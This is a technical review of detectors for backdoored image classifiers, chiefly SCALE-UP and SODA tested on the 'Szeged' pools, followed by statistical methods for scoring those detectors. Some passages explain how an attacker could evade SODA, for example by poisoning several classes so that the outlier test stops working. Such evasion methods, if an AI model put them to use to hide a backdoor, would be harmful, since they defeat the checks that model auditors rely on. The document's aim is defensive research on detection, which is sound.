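IBD-PSC averaged an AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 across seven attacks, but it needs more access than SCALE-UP. The tester must have the network's weights and about 100 clean images, and the network must use batch normalisation. Vision transformers normally use a different kind of normalisation, so the method wouldn't apply directly to the ViT pool that Berta and colleagues trained.

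### How SCALE-UP did in later tests

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *BBCaL*, also tested SCALE-UP against a new method of their own. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks that appear in more than one of the papers:

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.93 |
| ISSBA, a hidden pattern for each image | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.92 |
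| WaNet, a warp | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.78 |
| Blend, a faint picture over the whole image | not tested | 0.644 | 0.56 |

The patch and ISSBA results hold up well, but the WaNet result doesn't, and detection clearly fails on Blend. Hu and colleagues explain that Blend spreads its trigger over the whole image and that scaling easily destroys the pattern. Differences in training may explain some of the gap on WaNet. Guo and colleagues left out extra data augmentation for most of their attacks to show each attack's properties more clearly.

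Both later teams were promoting rival methods, but each included a SCALE-UP author, so the lower scores are unlikely to come from setting up the detector badly. The reported averages need more care, because the seven CIFAR-10 results that Hou and colleagues list for SCALE-UP average 0.87, while their table gives 0.731.

SCALE-UP did worse on larger photographs. Hu and colleagues tested it on Imagenette, one of the two main Szeged tasks, but with a different architecture, EfficientNet. Its AUROC was only 0.60 against the plain BadNets patch and averaged 0.64 over nine attacks. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, Hou and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.322 against IAD, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image. That is well below chance, so the triggered images were less stable than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC against the same attack was 0.967.

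BBCaL allows for triggers that make an image's label either more or less stable. It adds random noise in seven increasing amounts and records when the label first changes. A patch trigger tends to survive a lot of noise, while a trigger made for one particular image tends to stop working almost immediately. BBCaL therefore flags images whose label changes unusually early or late. Guo and colleagues had tried replacing brightening with noise, but they treated only stable labels as suspicious. Their AUROC fell to 0.497 on WaNet and 0.421 on ISSBA, compared with BBCaL's 0.95 on both.

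### From image scores to a model score

The mystery shopper has no triggered images to score. Berta and colleagues therefore ran SCALE-UP on three of the image sets they had used to compare networks: the training images, the test images, and the inverted images generated from the suspect network. For each network $\theta$ and image set $X$, they combined the scores into one number:

$$s(\theta)=\operatorname*{agg}_{x\in X}\,SPC_\theta(x)$$

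The aggregation, agg, was the average, median, maximum or standard deviation. They then chose the threshold that best separated the 14 clean networks from the 14 poisoned ones and reported the best aggregation for each pool, which favours the detector. Even so, Youden's J was only between 0.07 and 0.50 on the six main pools.

Some of these aggregations suit SCALE-UP poorly. In any normal network, at least one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images will probably keep its label at all five factors. The maximum is then 1 for every network and can't separate them. The median can take only a few values, so many networks will tie. The standard deviation can't distinguish a mostly stable network from a mostly unstable one, because it is 0.4 whether 20% or 80% of images score 1 and the rest score 0.

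The average avoids these problems, but on clean images it measures how stable a network's predictions are under brightening. This can depend on the colours in the training pictures, the architecture, and whether training included random changes in brightness, and need not depend on a backdoor. Guo and colleagues found that clean images lose confidence under brightening in both clean and poisoned networks. SCALE-UP works as a filter because triggered images behave differently from clean ones, but the whole-model test leaves out the triggered images.

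A weak signal could remain if poisoning makes the target class more stable, as the false alarms measured by Hou and colleagues suggest. Suppose SCALE-UP flags 25% of clean images in every class of a clean network, and poisoning raises this to 75% for one class out of ten. The share flagged across all classes rises only from 25% to 30%, a change that ordinary variation between random seeds could easily hide. Scoring each class separately and looking for an outlier would preserve more of the signal.

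### Where the labels go

The tester could also record which class the brightened images move to. Many of the Szeged networks tend to assign unfamiliar pictures to the attacked class, and a photograph brightened elevenfold is unfamiliar. If the attacked class is horse, the network might tend to label brightened dogs and ships as horses, while brightened horses keep their label. SPC would then fall for the other nine classes and rise for horse, and averaging over all the images would partly cancel the two effects. Counting the new labels would show that they are concentrated in one class.

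Results from Hou and colleagues give this idea some support. When they multiplied the parameters of a single early layer by 10, a network with the BadNets patch assigned every clean image to the attacker's class. In a network attacked with WaNet, scaling the first layer moved 54% of clean images to that class, and scaling the fifth moved all of them. But for an attack designed to evade detection, scaling the first layer moved fewer than 1%, however large the factor. The experiment also had no clean networks for comparison. A clean network may also send most distorted images to one class, so a tester would have to calibrate this count on reference models.

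### What the inverted images can add

Of the three image sets, only the inverted images might resemble the backdoor inputs, as the fruit-like pictures for the horse class did. The inverted images did best on the standard CIFAR-10 pool, with three more correct verdicts out of 28 than the test images.

Even if fruit-like pictures are found, SCALE-UP works only if their labels are unusually stable under brightening, and there is no strong reason to expect this. A network can overfit to a fixed patch, but the fruit pictures share no such pattern, and the Szeged networks learned them much as they learned real horses. Brightening may therefore change the label of a banana picture about as easily as that of a horse picture.

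How the images are made can also affect the score. An inverted image that barely passes the 50% confidence check will probably change label sooner than one with 99% confidence, with or without a backdoor. If the generator produces very saturated colours, many pixel values are already at 0 or 1, so brightening barely changes the picture. Before comparing networks, a tester should check that inverted images from clean and poisoned networks have similar starting confidences and similar shares of pixel values at 0 or 1.

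### Mistakes that change the score

The code should multiply the original colour values, cut them off at 1, and then apply the network's normalisation, in that order. Suppose normalisation subtracts a mean of 0.49 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25. A dark grey value of 0.3 should become 0.9 at factor 3, which is nearly white. If the code normalises first, 0.3 becomes −0.76, and tripling it gives −2.28, which corresponds to a colour value of −0.08, darker than black. This increases the contrast instead of brightening the image. Berta and colleagues mention matching the normalisation when they ran SODA, but they don't give the order they used for SCALE-UP. Looking at a few saved scaled images is enough to catch this mistake. It also catches code that stores colours from 0 to 255 but cuts them off at 1, which turns every picture almost black.

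Adversarially trained networks need their own threshold. If their resistance to small changes carries over to brightening, nearly every image will score close to 1, leaving little room for a backdoor to raise the average. It may not carry over, because the stronger Szeged training covers pixel changes of only up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, while tripling a value of 60 changes it by 120. Berta and colleagues didn't measure how stable these networks are under brightening. The converted detector's J was lower than on the matching standard pool in ten of twelve comparisons, which is consistent with a ceiling effect but doesn't establish one. A tester can check for one by comparing the average SPC of the clean networks from each kind of training.

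A poor model-level result is also weak evidence about how well SCALE-UP works as an input filter, which does receive triggered images. A positive control can show how much detection performance the conversion loses. The tester trains a few networks with an ordinary patch backdoor and first runs SCALE-UP on triggered and clean images, which should give an AUROC of about 0.93 to 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The tester then withholds the triggered images and uses only the aggregated scores. If SCALE-UP detects the patch in the first run but can't tell the backdoored networks from clean ones in the second, the conversion caused the failure, not semantic backdoors.

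Even with real traffic, judging a whole model would be slow. Suppose SCALE-UP flags 25% of clean images and every triggered one, and 1 image in 100 carries a trigger. The share of flagged images would then rise from 25% to 25.75%. The tester would need about 13,000 images before this rise was twice the random sampling error, and would also need to know very precisely what share of clean images SCALE-UP normally flags on that network.

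The Szeged pools could be used to test SCALE-UP fairly against semantic backdoors, because whoever builds a pool knows which pictures activate each backdoor. For a network that classifies fruit as horses, the tester would run SCALE-UP on ordinary test images and on fruit pictures that weren't used in training, then calculate the AUROC for separating the two groups. Berta and colleagues report no such test. A high AUROC would mean that SCALE-UP can detect these backdoor inputs and that the model-level test fails because it doesn't have them. If the AUROC were near 0.5, brightening wouldn't reveal the inputs even when they are available, and better aggregation of the same scores would be unlikely to help.

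## Running SODA, which looks for unusual neurons behind one class

SODA is the only detector in the Szeged comparison designed specifically for semantic backdoors. It doesn't need pictures that activate the backdoor, which SCALE-UP needs but doesn't have when judging a whole model. SODA changes hidden neurons one at a time and measures how much each class depends on them. Sun and colleagues reason that if a network classifies green cars as frogs, the neurons that respond to green and to wheels must together push it towards "frog". The frog class should then depend on a different mix of neurons from the other classes.

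### Changing one neuron at a time

Let $x$ be the value of a hidden neuron on a clean image. SODA replaces it with $x'=ax+b$, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and records the logit $y_c$ of every class $c$. The neuron's causal attribution to class $c$ is

$$CA_c(x)=\big|\,E[y_c]-E[y_c\mid do(x=x')]\,\big|$$

where $E$ is an average over clean images and $do(x=x')$ stands for the forced change. Sun and colleagues set both $a$ and $b$ to 1, so they simply add 1 to the neuron's value. If that raises the average frog logit from 2.0 to 2.9, the neuron's attribution to frog is 0.9.

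The added constant matters because a backdoor neuron may be silent on clean images, in which case removing it or multiplying its value changes nothing. In a check on 14 poisoned networks, Sun and colleagues used the real backdoor images to find neurons that stood out on those images but not on clean ones. SODA's attributions, calculated from clean images alone, identified 90% of these neurons, compared with 63% for an older technique, influence estimation.

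SODA normally examines the last hidden layer, where the calculation becomes very simple. In a ResNet-18, these neurons feed the logits through a single linear layer:

$$y_c=\sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i+d_c$$

Adding 1 to neuron $i$ changes $y_c$ by exactly $w_{c,i}$ for any image, so the attribution is $|w_{c,i}|$. A tester can check an installation by confirming that the attributions match the absolute values of the final layer's weights. The clean images therefore don't affect this step unless the tester chooses a different $a$ or an earlier layer.

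SODA worked less well on earlier layers. On two poisoned ResNet-18s, it found both backdoors using the next-deepest layer that Sun and colleagues tried, one using a middle layer, and neither using a shallow layer. Analyzing the shallow layer also took almost ten hours per network, compared with less than a minute for the last layer.

### Finding the odd class

Each class now has a list of attributions, one per neuron. SODA calculates the Pearson correlation between a class's list and the average list of all the other classes:

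$$PCC(u,v)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(u,v)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}$$

SODA does this separately for clean images from each class and averages the results. A class with an abnormally low correlation is the suspected target.

For the digit network that reads an 8 on a blue background as a 3, class 3 had the lowest correlation, 0.45, and class 8 the next lowest, 0.60. The other eight, from low to high, were 0.64, 0.66, 0.67, 0.69, 0.69, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.74. SODA applies the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse. The median is 0.68 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.035, so class 3 has an anomaly index of

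$$\frac{|0.45-0.68|}{1.4826\times 0.035}\approx 4.4$$

The cutoff is 2, so SODA flags the network and identifies class 3. Class 8 has an index of 1.5. If its correlation had been 0.57 instead of 0.60, SODA would have flagged class 8 too.

The paper describes the median absolute deviation (MAD) as the mean of the deviations, although it is normally their median. With the mean, class 3 would score 2.9 and still stand out, but a weaker outlier might not. Anyone reimplementing SODA should therefore check which one the published code uses.

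SODA then looks for the victim class, whose images the backdoor causes the network to misclassify as the target. It runs clean images of every other class through the network and picks the class with an abnormally high average logit for the target. In the digit network, clean 8s had an average logit of 1.67 for class 3, and the runner-up had 1.08. The index for the 8s is only 1.6 by the printed formula, which is below the cutoff, but 2.4 without the factor of 1.4826. This discrepancy is another reason to consult the code.

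To repair a network, SODA alters clean images of the victim class until the network assigns them to the target class. It then briefly retrains the weights connected to the suspicious neurons, using these images with their correct labels and a small clean set. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero in all 14 poisoned networks, while accuracy dropped by about 2 percentage points. However, some of these rates were measured on very few images. For the green cars, the changes that Sun and colleagues report for other repair methods are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the test set contained only seven green cars.

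### The original results

Sun and colleagues trained 14 poisoned and 7 clean networks on six datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, clothing, digits on coloured backgrounds, sign-language letters, and photographs of 101 kinds of object. Each dataset had two backdoors. One of the clothing backdoors causes T-shirts with horizontal stripes to be classified as pullovers. Each CIFAR-10 backdoor was put in two networks, a ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

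SODA flagged all 14 poisoned networks, identified the right victim and target each time, and did not flag any of the 7 clean ones. It never took more than three minutes. The table gives the other detectors' results on the same networks, with Youden's J calculated from the yes-or-no results. Leave-one-out measures a neuron's importance by removing it. Ex-Ray gives a probability that a network is poisoned, and here anything above 60% counts as a detection.

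| Detector | Poisoned networks flagged (of 14) | Right classes named | Clean networks flagged (of 7) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ex-Ray | 9 | names none | 0 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.36 |

SODA has a clear lead, but seven clean networks are too few to estimate its false alarm rate well. A detector that wrongly flags a third of clean networks would still pass all seven about 6% of the time. Sun and colleagues also trained four clean digit networks in which one class had between 1% and 100% as many images as the others, and SODA passed all of them. These results suggest that having too few images in a class doesn't cause false alarms, but they don't test the effect of having too many, as the attacked class does in the Szeged pools.

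They also tried to train a network that would evade SODA, and succeeded only when the network's accuracy fell below 22%. The attack wasn't aimed very precisely, because it made the activations of the last hidden neurons more alike across images, whereas SODA compares the neurons' effects across classes. Penalising low correlations between the classes' final-layer weights would be a harder test of SODA.

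### Green cars and fruit

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' definition of a semantic backdoor excludes only triggers that require changing the digital image, so the trigger can even be a feature that only the attacker has, such as a special hat. The definition covers both the relabelled green cars in SODA's tests, which belong to one of the task's classes, and the fruit in the Szeged pools, which belongs to none.

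The two attacks may leave different traces because of how training adjusts the final layer. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) work through this for added triggers in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. For a single training image, the weights $W_c$ of class $c$ change by

$$W_c \leftarrow W_c+\eta\,(y_c-\hat y_c)\,z$$

Here $z$ holds the activations of the last hidden neurons, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. Each training image therefore strengthens the links from its active neurons to its labelled class and weakens their links to the other classes. When an attacker patches images from every class and labels them all "horse", the horse class accumulates links to neurons from all those classes.

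Training on a green car labelled as a frog strengthens the links from the wheel neurons to the frog class, while training on thousands of ordinary cars weakens them. These opposing effects can leave the frog class with an unusual reliance on neurons that belong mainly to another class, which SODA was built to detect.

Fruit creates much less conflict because there is no correctly labelled fruit in the training data. The network can therefore use some neurons for fruit and link them to horse, so the horse class looks like any class that contains two kinds of picture. With about 2,500 fruit pictures, these links could be strong, which might lower the correlation for horse and help SODA, but they need not resemble the pattern left by a green car.

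SODA would also miss one possible part of the trace. Many Szeged networks tend to classify unfamiliar pictures as the attacked class. If a network does this partly by raising the constant $d_c$ for that class, the change won't show up in the attributions, because the constant is the same before and after the intervention and cancels out.

This is inferred from how training works, since neither team tested both attacks. Ex-Ray's results are weak evidence that the difference matters. It did fairly well on the relabelled pictures but little better than guessing on the Szeged Imagenette pools, although the images and the training differed too. A direct test would be to plant green-car backdoors in ResNet-18s trained with the Szeged recipe. These networks would also serve as a positive control for SODA, since Berta and colleagues don't report one. Sun and colleagues' own ResNet-18s wouldn't be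 a good replacement because they reached only about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% in the standard Szeged pool.

### How the Szeged team ran it

Berta and colleagues ran the published code on their CIFAR-10 pools, changing the input normalisation to match their networks. The repository lists several recommended settings for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they reported results for whichever did best, which favours SODA.

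They also kept only the yes-or-no verdict. If a network classifies fruit as a horse and SODA names ship as the target, that still counts as a correct detection. This is reasonable because the mystery shopper mainly wants to know whether a backdoor exists. But a yes-or-no verdict can be right by accident. K-Arm flagged half of Sun and colleagues' poisoned networks but never named the right classes, and it flagged almost the same share of clean networks.

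Recording which class SODA names would take no extra work and would make a small pool of networks more informative. A detector that picks one of ten classes at random will name the attacked class about 10% of the time. If SODA flagged nine poisoned networks and named the right class in seven of them, that would be very hard to explain by chance, even if false alarms on clean networks kept J low.

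In the published procedure, SODA flags a model once it finds a target class, before it looks for a victim class. A tester should also confirm that the code works this way. If the code withdraws the alarm when no victim stands out, it could discard correct detections in the Szeged pools, which have no victim class because no class loses any images.

### Ten classes and one outlier

SODA compares each class with the other classes of the same network, so a ten-class network gives it only ten numbers from which to estimate both the normal value and the normal spread. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) shows that the MAD is too low on average in small samples. The paper's formula for this error, fitted to larger samples, gives about 8% for ten values. A cutoff of 2 then works like a cutoff of about 1.8. If the correlations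 of clean classes followed a normal distribution, this would raise the chance of a false alarm on a ten-class network from about 20% to nearly 30%.

Networks with more classes give a better estimate of the spread but more chances for a false alarm. Under the same assumption of a normal distribution, SODA would wrongly flag a clean network with 101 classes about nine times in ten. It did not flag the clean 101-class network in Sun and colleagues' tests, so probably either the correlations of clean classes are more even than a normal distribution, or the code applies a stricter rule than the paper describes. A tester who has clean reference networks can count the false alarms directly.

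The method can't work with only two classes. It compares each class with the other, so the two correlations are identical and neither can be an outlier. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) explain in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that trigger searches that compare classes have the same limitation. These searches need plenty of classes without a backdoor to establish what is normal.

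An attacker can poison those classes too. Park and colleagues show that the MAD of ten values can withstand four corrupted ones. Suppose four attacked classes each have a correlation of 0.45 and the others have 0.64, 0.66, 0.68, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72. Each attacked class has an index of 2.1, just enough for an alarm. If the attacker also poisons the class at 0.64 and its correlation drops to 0.45, the index of every attacked class falls to 0.7. If the attacker poisons all ten classes and their correlations fall by the same amount, the median falls by that amount too and the indices don't change.

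Berta and colleagues ran this test, and SODA's J fell from 0.64 to 0.21 on the pool with the stronger adversarial training. On the standard pool it was close to zero either way. But ten backdoors change a network so much that it is easy to detect by comparing its outputs with those of clean networks.

Xiang and colleagues avoid comparing classes altogether. For each image, they find the smallest change that makes the network switch its label, then apply the same change to other images of the same class. The average share of images that also switch is the expected transferability (ET). For two random images of a class,

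$$ET=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{MT}-P_{NT})$$

where $P_{MT}$ is the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{NT}$ the probability that neither does. In a clean network most changes work on one image only, so ET should stay below ½. A planted pattern works on nearly every image and pushes ET above ½, however many classes are attacked. But this again relies on one small change that works across many images, which a backdoor triggered by fruit may not provide.

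The Szeged authority has a simpler remedy, since it already owns 14 clean networks. It could compare a suspect's horse class with the horse class of each clean network, rather than with the suspect's other nine classes. This would reveal a drop in all ten correlations, and the estimate of what is normal would be based on 140 numbers instead of ten. But SODA would then need reference models, and not needing them is its main practical advantage over ModelDiff.

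## Setting thresholds and scoring the detectors

Most detectors give each network a score and flag it when the score crosses a threshold. The same scores can give useless results at one threshold and perfect results at another. Before comparing detectors, a tester has to decide how to set their thresholds and how much they can conclude from 28 networks.

### Published and calibrated thresholds

Some detectors come with a fixed threshold, such as 2 for Neural Cleanse or 100 for DFTND. Using the fixed threshold requires no reference models and tests the detector as a new user would run it. But the developers chose that threshold for their own networks, and scores on other networks can fall in a very different range.

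Suppose DFTND scores the 14 clean networks in a pool between 5 and 9, and the 14 poisoned ones between 10 and 14. A threshold of 9.5 would separate the two groups perfectly, but a threshold of 100 flags nothing, so J is 0. The DFTND scores that Berta and colleagues obtained were all far below 100, and they may have been separated like this or completely mixed, since J would be 0 in both cases.

The alternative is to calibrate the threshold on reference models. For their own method, Berta and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest J on the reference pool. A range of thresholds usually gives the same J, because no verdict changes until the threshold passes another network's score. They take the middle of that range. If several ranges tie, they use the highest one, which flags the fewest models.

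The Szeged comparison did not set thresholds the same way for every detector. For their own method and ModelDiff, Berta and colleagues set the threshold on the other models in the pool. For SCALE-UP, they set it on the same models they were scoring. They ran K-Arm, Ex-Ray and DFTND with published settings, and SODA with whichever of several published settings did best. Some of the differences between detectors may therefore come from the thresholds. A fairer comparison would report two results for each detector, one with its published threshold and one with a threshold calibrated the same way for all. This would take no extra detector runs, because the scores already exist.

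Choosing a better threshold can't fix a detector that ranks models badly. BTI-DBF, for example, has no threshold of its own, so it flags every network. Yang and colleagues added a threshold on the share of predictions that fall in the most common class. With a threshold of 0.1, BTI-DBF still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network, and it found the BadNets patch in 72% of trials. With a threshold of 1.0, it flagged clean networks in 60% of trials and found the patch in only 12%. Raising the threshold therefore reduced false alarms by 40 percentage points but detections by 60.

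Yu and colleagues re-tuned the competing detectors' thresholds for every combination of dataset and architecture, using models outside the test set. BARBIE's false alarm rate remained high even so. For HTell, their own detector, they chose the threshold that caught the most backdoors while keeping false alarms below 5%. They had 85 clean networks for this, or about six or seven per architecture if they divided them evenly. One false alarm in seven is 14%, so the limit would have allowed none. In the main test, HTell stayed below the limit, wrongly flagging 2.1% of the 426 clean networks.

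### J, AUROC and low false alarm rates

AUROC requires no threshold because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models. DFTND's AUROC would show whether its scores distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. But AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that no authority would use because they cause too many false alarms. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is a stricter measure. When that false positive rate is zero, it is the share of poisoned models that a detector can flag without flagging any clean ones.

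These measures can disagree sharply. The table shows three invented rankings of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models:

| Ranking, most suspicious first | AUROC | Best J | Poisoned models flagged with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 poisoned, 14 clean, 7 poisoned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 7 clean, 14 poisoned, 7 clean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 clean, 14 poisoned, 13 clean | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0% |

The first two rankings have the same AUROC and the same J, but only the first would help an authority that can't accept any false accusations. The third ranking is nearly perfect, yet one odd clean model reduces the strictest measure to zero. On a small pool, that measure depends too heavily on a single network to be reported alone.

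A pool with 14 clean models also can't measure a false positive rate of 5%, because the possible rates are 0%, 7%, 14% and so on. Suppose the authority sets its threshold at the highest score among its 14 clean models. If an honest provider's model comes from the same distribution, it is as likely as each of the other 14 to have the highest score, so it has a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of exceeding the threshold. Reducing this to 1% would take 99 clean models.

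The choice of measure can also change what developers work on. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Each detector gave a probability $p$ that a model was poisoned, and its penalty was $-\ln p$ if the model was poisoned and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it was clean. For a clean model, the penalty is 6.9 for an output of 0.999 and 2.3 for an output of 0.9, although both are the same wrong verdict. Reese and colleagues say that the early detectors were often right about which models were poisoned but gave badly calibrated probabilities, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities.

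In one round, a team allowed its detector only two outputs, 0 and 0.92. This gave the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUROC of 0.958. A version with more varied outputs had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but its AUROC of 0.992 was the highest of the round. TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure. That was sensible for comparing detection methods, but a user still needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide.

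### What 28 verdicts can prove

Berta and colleagues check their results with a binomial test. Its p-value is the probability that random guessing would get at least as many verdicts right, and by convention a result is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With 28 models, 18 correct verdicts (J = 0.29) have a p-value of 0.09 and 19 (J = 0.36) have a p-value of 0.04, so J must reach 0.36 to be significant.

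A high J also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Berta and colleagues calculate a lower 95% confidence bound, roughly the lowest true J compatible with the result. For a perfect score, the bound is 0.80, because a detector that judges 90% of models correctly has a true J of 0.80 and would get all 28 right about 5% of the time. The bound is 0.58 for an observed J of 0.86 and 0.01 for an observed J of 0.36.

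The test assumes that the tester fixed the detector, its settings and its threshold before seeing the results. SODA's J of 0.64 on the CIFAR-10 pool with the stronger adversarial training has a p-value of 0.0005, which is significant even without that assumption. Multiplying a p-value by the number of attempts cautiously corrects for picking the best one, and this p-value would stay below 5% even after correcting for 100 attempts. SCALE-UP's results need a different correction because its threshold came from the models being scored.

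### Correcting for a tuned threshold

With enough thresholds to choose from, even a meaningless score will separate some clean models from some poisoned ones. Berta and colleagues don't correct SCALE-UP's results for this. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, requires only counting.

With $n$ clean and $n$ poisoned models and no tied scores, the threshold can start so high that nothing is flagged, then drop past one model at a time. Each poisoned model it passes raises J by $1/n$, and each clean one lowers J by $1/n$. J therefore follows a walk that starts at 0, with nothing flagged, and ends at 0, with everything flagged, and the best J is the highest point of that walk.

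If the score carries no information, all $\binom{2n}{n}$ orders of clean and poisoned models are equally likely. To count the walks that reach a height of $k/n$, take each one and reverse every step after it first gets there, so that up becomes down and down becomes up. The walk now ends at $2k/n$ instead of 0, which means it has $n+k$ steps up and $n-k$ steps down. There are $\binom{2n}{n-k}$ walks of this kind, and each comes from exactly one original walk. Therefore

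$$P\left(J_{best}\ge \frac{k}{n}\right)=\frac{\binom{2n}{n-k}}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

A set of two clean and two poisoned models is small enough to check the formula by hand. Of the six possible orders, four allow a J of at least 0.5 and one of those allows a J of 1, which matches the formula.

Adding these probabilities for every $k$ from 1 to $n$ and dividing by $n$ gives the average best J of a meaningless score:

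$$E[J_{best}]=\frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}}-1\right)$$

For $n=14$ this is 0.20. With 50 models of each kind it would still be 0.12. The correction makes a large difference to the p-values for 28 models:

| J | p-value, threshold fixed in advance | p-value, threshold tuned on the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
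| 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

SCALE-UP's best J on any of the six main pools was 0.50, with a corrected p-value of 0.03. The correction doesn't account for choosing the best of four aggregations, which could raise the p-value to as much as 0.12. The more similar the aggregations' scores are, the smaller this increase would be.

SCALE-UP's 18 results, from three image sets on each of these pools, have an average J of 0.25. A meaningless score would average 0.20 with one aggregation and about 0.34 with the best of four unrelated aggregations. Overall, these results look much like chance, although Berta and colleagues describe SCALE-UP's performance as reasonably good in some scenarios.

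Tied scores reduce the number of possible thresholds, so the formula overstates how well a detector can do by chance when there are many ties. The formula also assumes that a high score always counts as suspicious. If the tester could choose the direction as well as the threshold, small p-values would nearly double. The best J is the one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, so standard software can calculate p-values for pools of unequal size.

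A permutation test handles all these complications. The tester shuffles the labels "clean" and "poisoned" among the models, repeats every choice of threshold and aggregation, and records the best J. The p-value is the share of a few thousand such shuffles that give a J at least as high as the J from the real labels. The detector doesn't have to run again, but for a method such as ModelDiff, each shuffle changes which models serve as clean references, so the tester must recalculate the median distances from the stored comparisons.

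### Why leave-one-out scoring can fall below chance

Berta and colleagues avoid this bias in their own method by setting the threshold on 27 of the 28 models, using it to judge the remaining one, and repeating this for every model. But leaving a model out shifts the threshold slightly towards the wrong verdict on that model.

Suppose a high threshold flags 5 of the 14 poisoned models and 3 of the 14 clean ones, while a lower one flags 8 poisoned and 6 clean. Both have a J of 2/14, or 0.14. Leaving out a clean model whose score lies between the two thresholds removes one of the lower threshold's false alarms, so its J rises to 8/14 − 5/13, or 0.19. The higher threshold's J falls to 5/14 − 3/13, or 0.13. The lower threshold is therefore selected, and it wrongly flags the model that was left out.

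Leaving out a poisoned model between the thresholds has the opposite effect. The upper threshold now has the higher J, 0.17 to 0.11, so the detector misses the backdoor. If these are the only two thresholds considered, the method misjudges all six models between them and gets 13 of 28 right. Its J is −0.07, although either threshold would have scored 0.14 if the tester had fixed it in advance.

The tilt rarely matters when the scores separate the groups clearly, because one range of thresholds is much better than the rest. It matters most when the score is nearly meaningless and many thresholds are almost equally good. This may explain why the Szeged method scored −0.43 on the face-recognition pool when it compared networks on random noise. Only 8 of its 28 verdicts were right, and coin flips would do that badly or worse about 2% of the time. The poisoned networks may also have been closer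 to the clean references on noise than the clean networks were to each other. The AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, since it would be well below 0.5 under the second.

A separate test set removes the bias, but its models can't be used to set the threshold. Berta and colleagues used one to study pool size and another, with 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, for the harder test with disguised backdoors. When no models can be spared for a test set, a permutation test that repeats the whole leave-one-out procedure gives the correct chance level.

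### Two detectors on the same models

Testing two detectors on the same models allows a paired comparison, which is better than treating their results as separate experiments. Models that both detectors classify correctly, or both misclassify, don't show which detector is better, so McNemar's test counts only the models that exactly one detector classifies correctly. If the detectors are equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

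If one detector is right on all five models where the two disagree, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. With six such models, it is 0.03. On a pool of 28, two detectors must therefore differ by at least six correct verdicts, or 0.43 in J, for the difference to be significant, and many gaps that look large in a table are smaller than this.

On the standard Imagenette pool, the Szeged method got 26 verdicts right when it used ordinary test images, and ModelDiff got 18. Berta and colleagues don't say which models each method misjudged, so the exact p-value is unknown. It is 0.008 if ModelDiff also misjudged both of the models that the Szeged method got wrong, and 0.04 if the two methods had no errors in common, so the difference is significant either way. On the standard CIFAR-10 pool, the scores were 26 and 25, and the difference is not significant.

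Combining pools gives more statistical power. Over the six main pools, the Szeged method with test images got 162 of 168 verdicts right and ModelDiff got 145. The p-value would be about 0.002 even if the two methods had no errors in common. That figure is somewhat too small, because Berta and colleagues chose their settings partly on these pools, but the advantage is unlikely to be luck. Publishing every detector's score for every model would let readers run such tests exactly.

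### Counting networks instead of runs

Many detectors start their search at random, so they can give different verdicts on the same network. Yang and colleagues' percentages come from five runs per network, which measure this variation well but don't show how a detector would do on other networks.

PT-RED, an inversion detector, gave no false alarms in 50 trials on TinyImageNet, but those trials used only ten different clean networks. With no false alarms on ten networks, the actual false positive rate could still be up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The same result on 50 different clean networks would have lowered that limit to about 6%.

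The effective number of trials usually lies somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same network, 50 trials on ten networks are worth about

$$\frac{50}{1+4\rho}$$

independent trials. This gives 50 if the runs are unrelated, 17 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 10 if the verdict never changes. The simplest solution is to average the detector's scores over the five runs and give each network one verdict. The tester can report the variation between runs separately.

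Networks can also appear in more than one pool. Berta and colleagues built five pools of disguised backdoors for each of two tasks. All five pools for a task contain the same 14 clean networks, which also belong to the matching main pool, so one unusual clean network can cause a false alarm in all six. Adding up the verdicts on clean networks across these pools would make the false positive rate look much more certain than it is.

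### Overfitting and sensitive settings

A detector can also overfit to the models its developers worked with. TrojAI's test teams checked for this by running detectors from the fourth round on that round's training set, test set and second withheld set. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models and poorly on both withheld sets. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the withheld sets, and met the round's target.

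Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, so they might have improved their test scores by trial and error without learning anything general. Reese and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the cases they examined, because detectors did about as well on the second withheld set as on the first. This check isn't possible on a public benchmark without a second withheld set.

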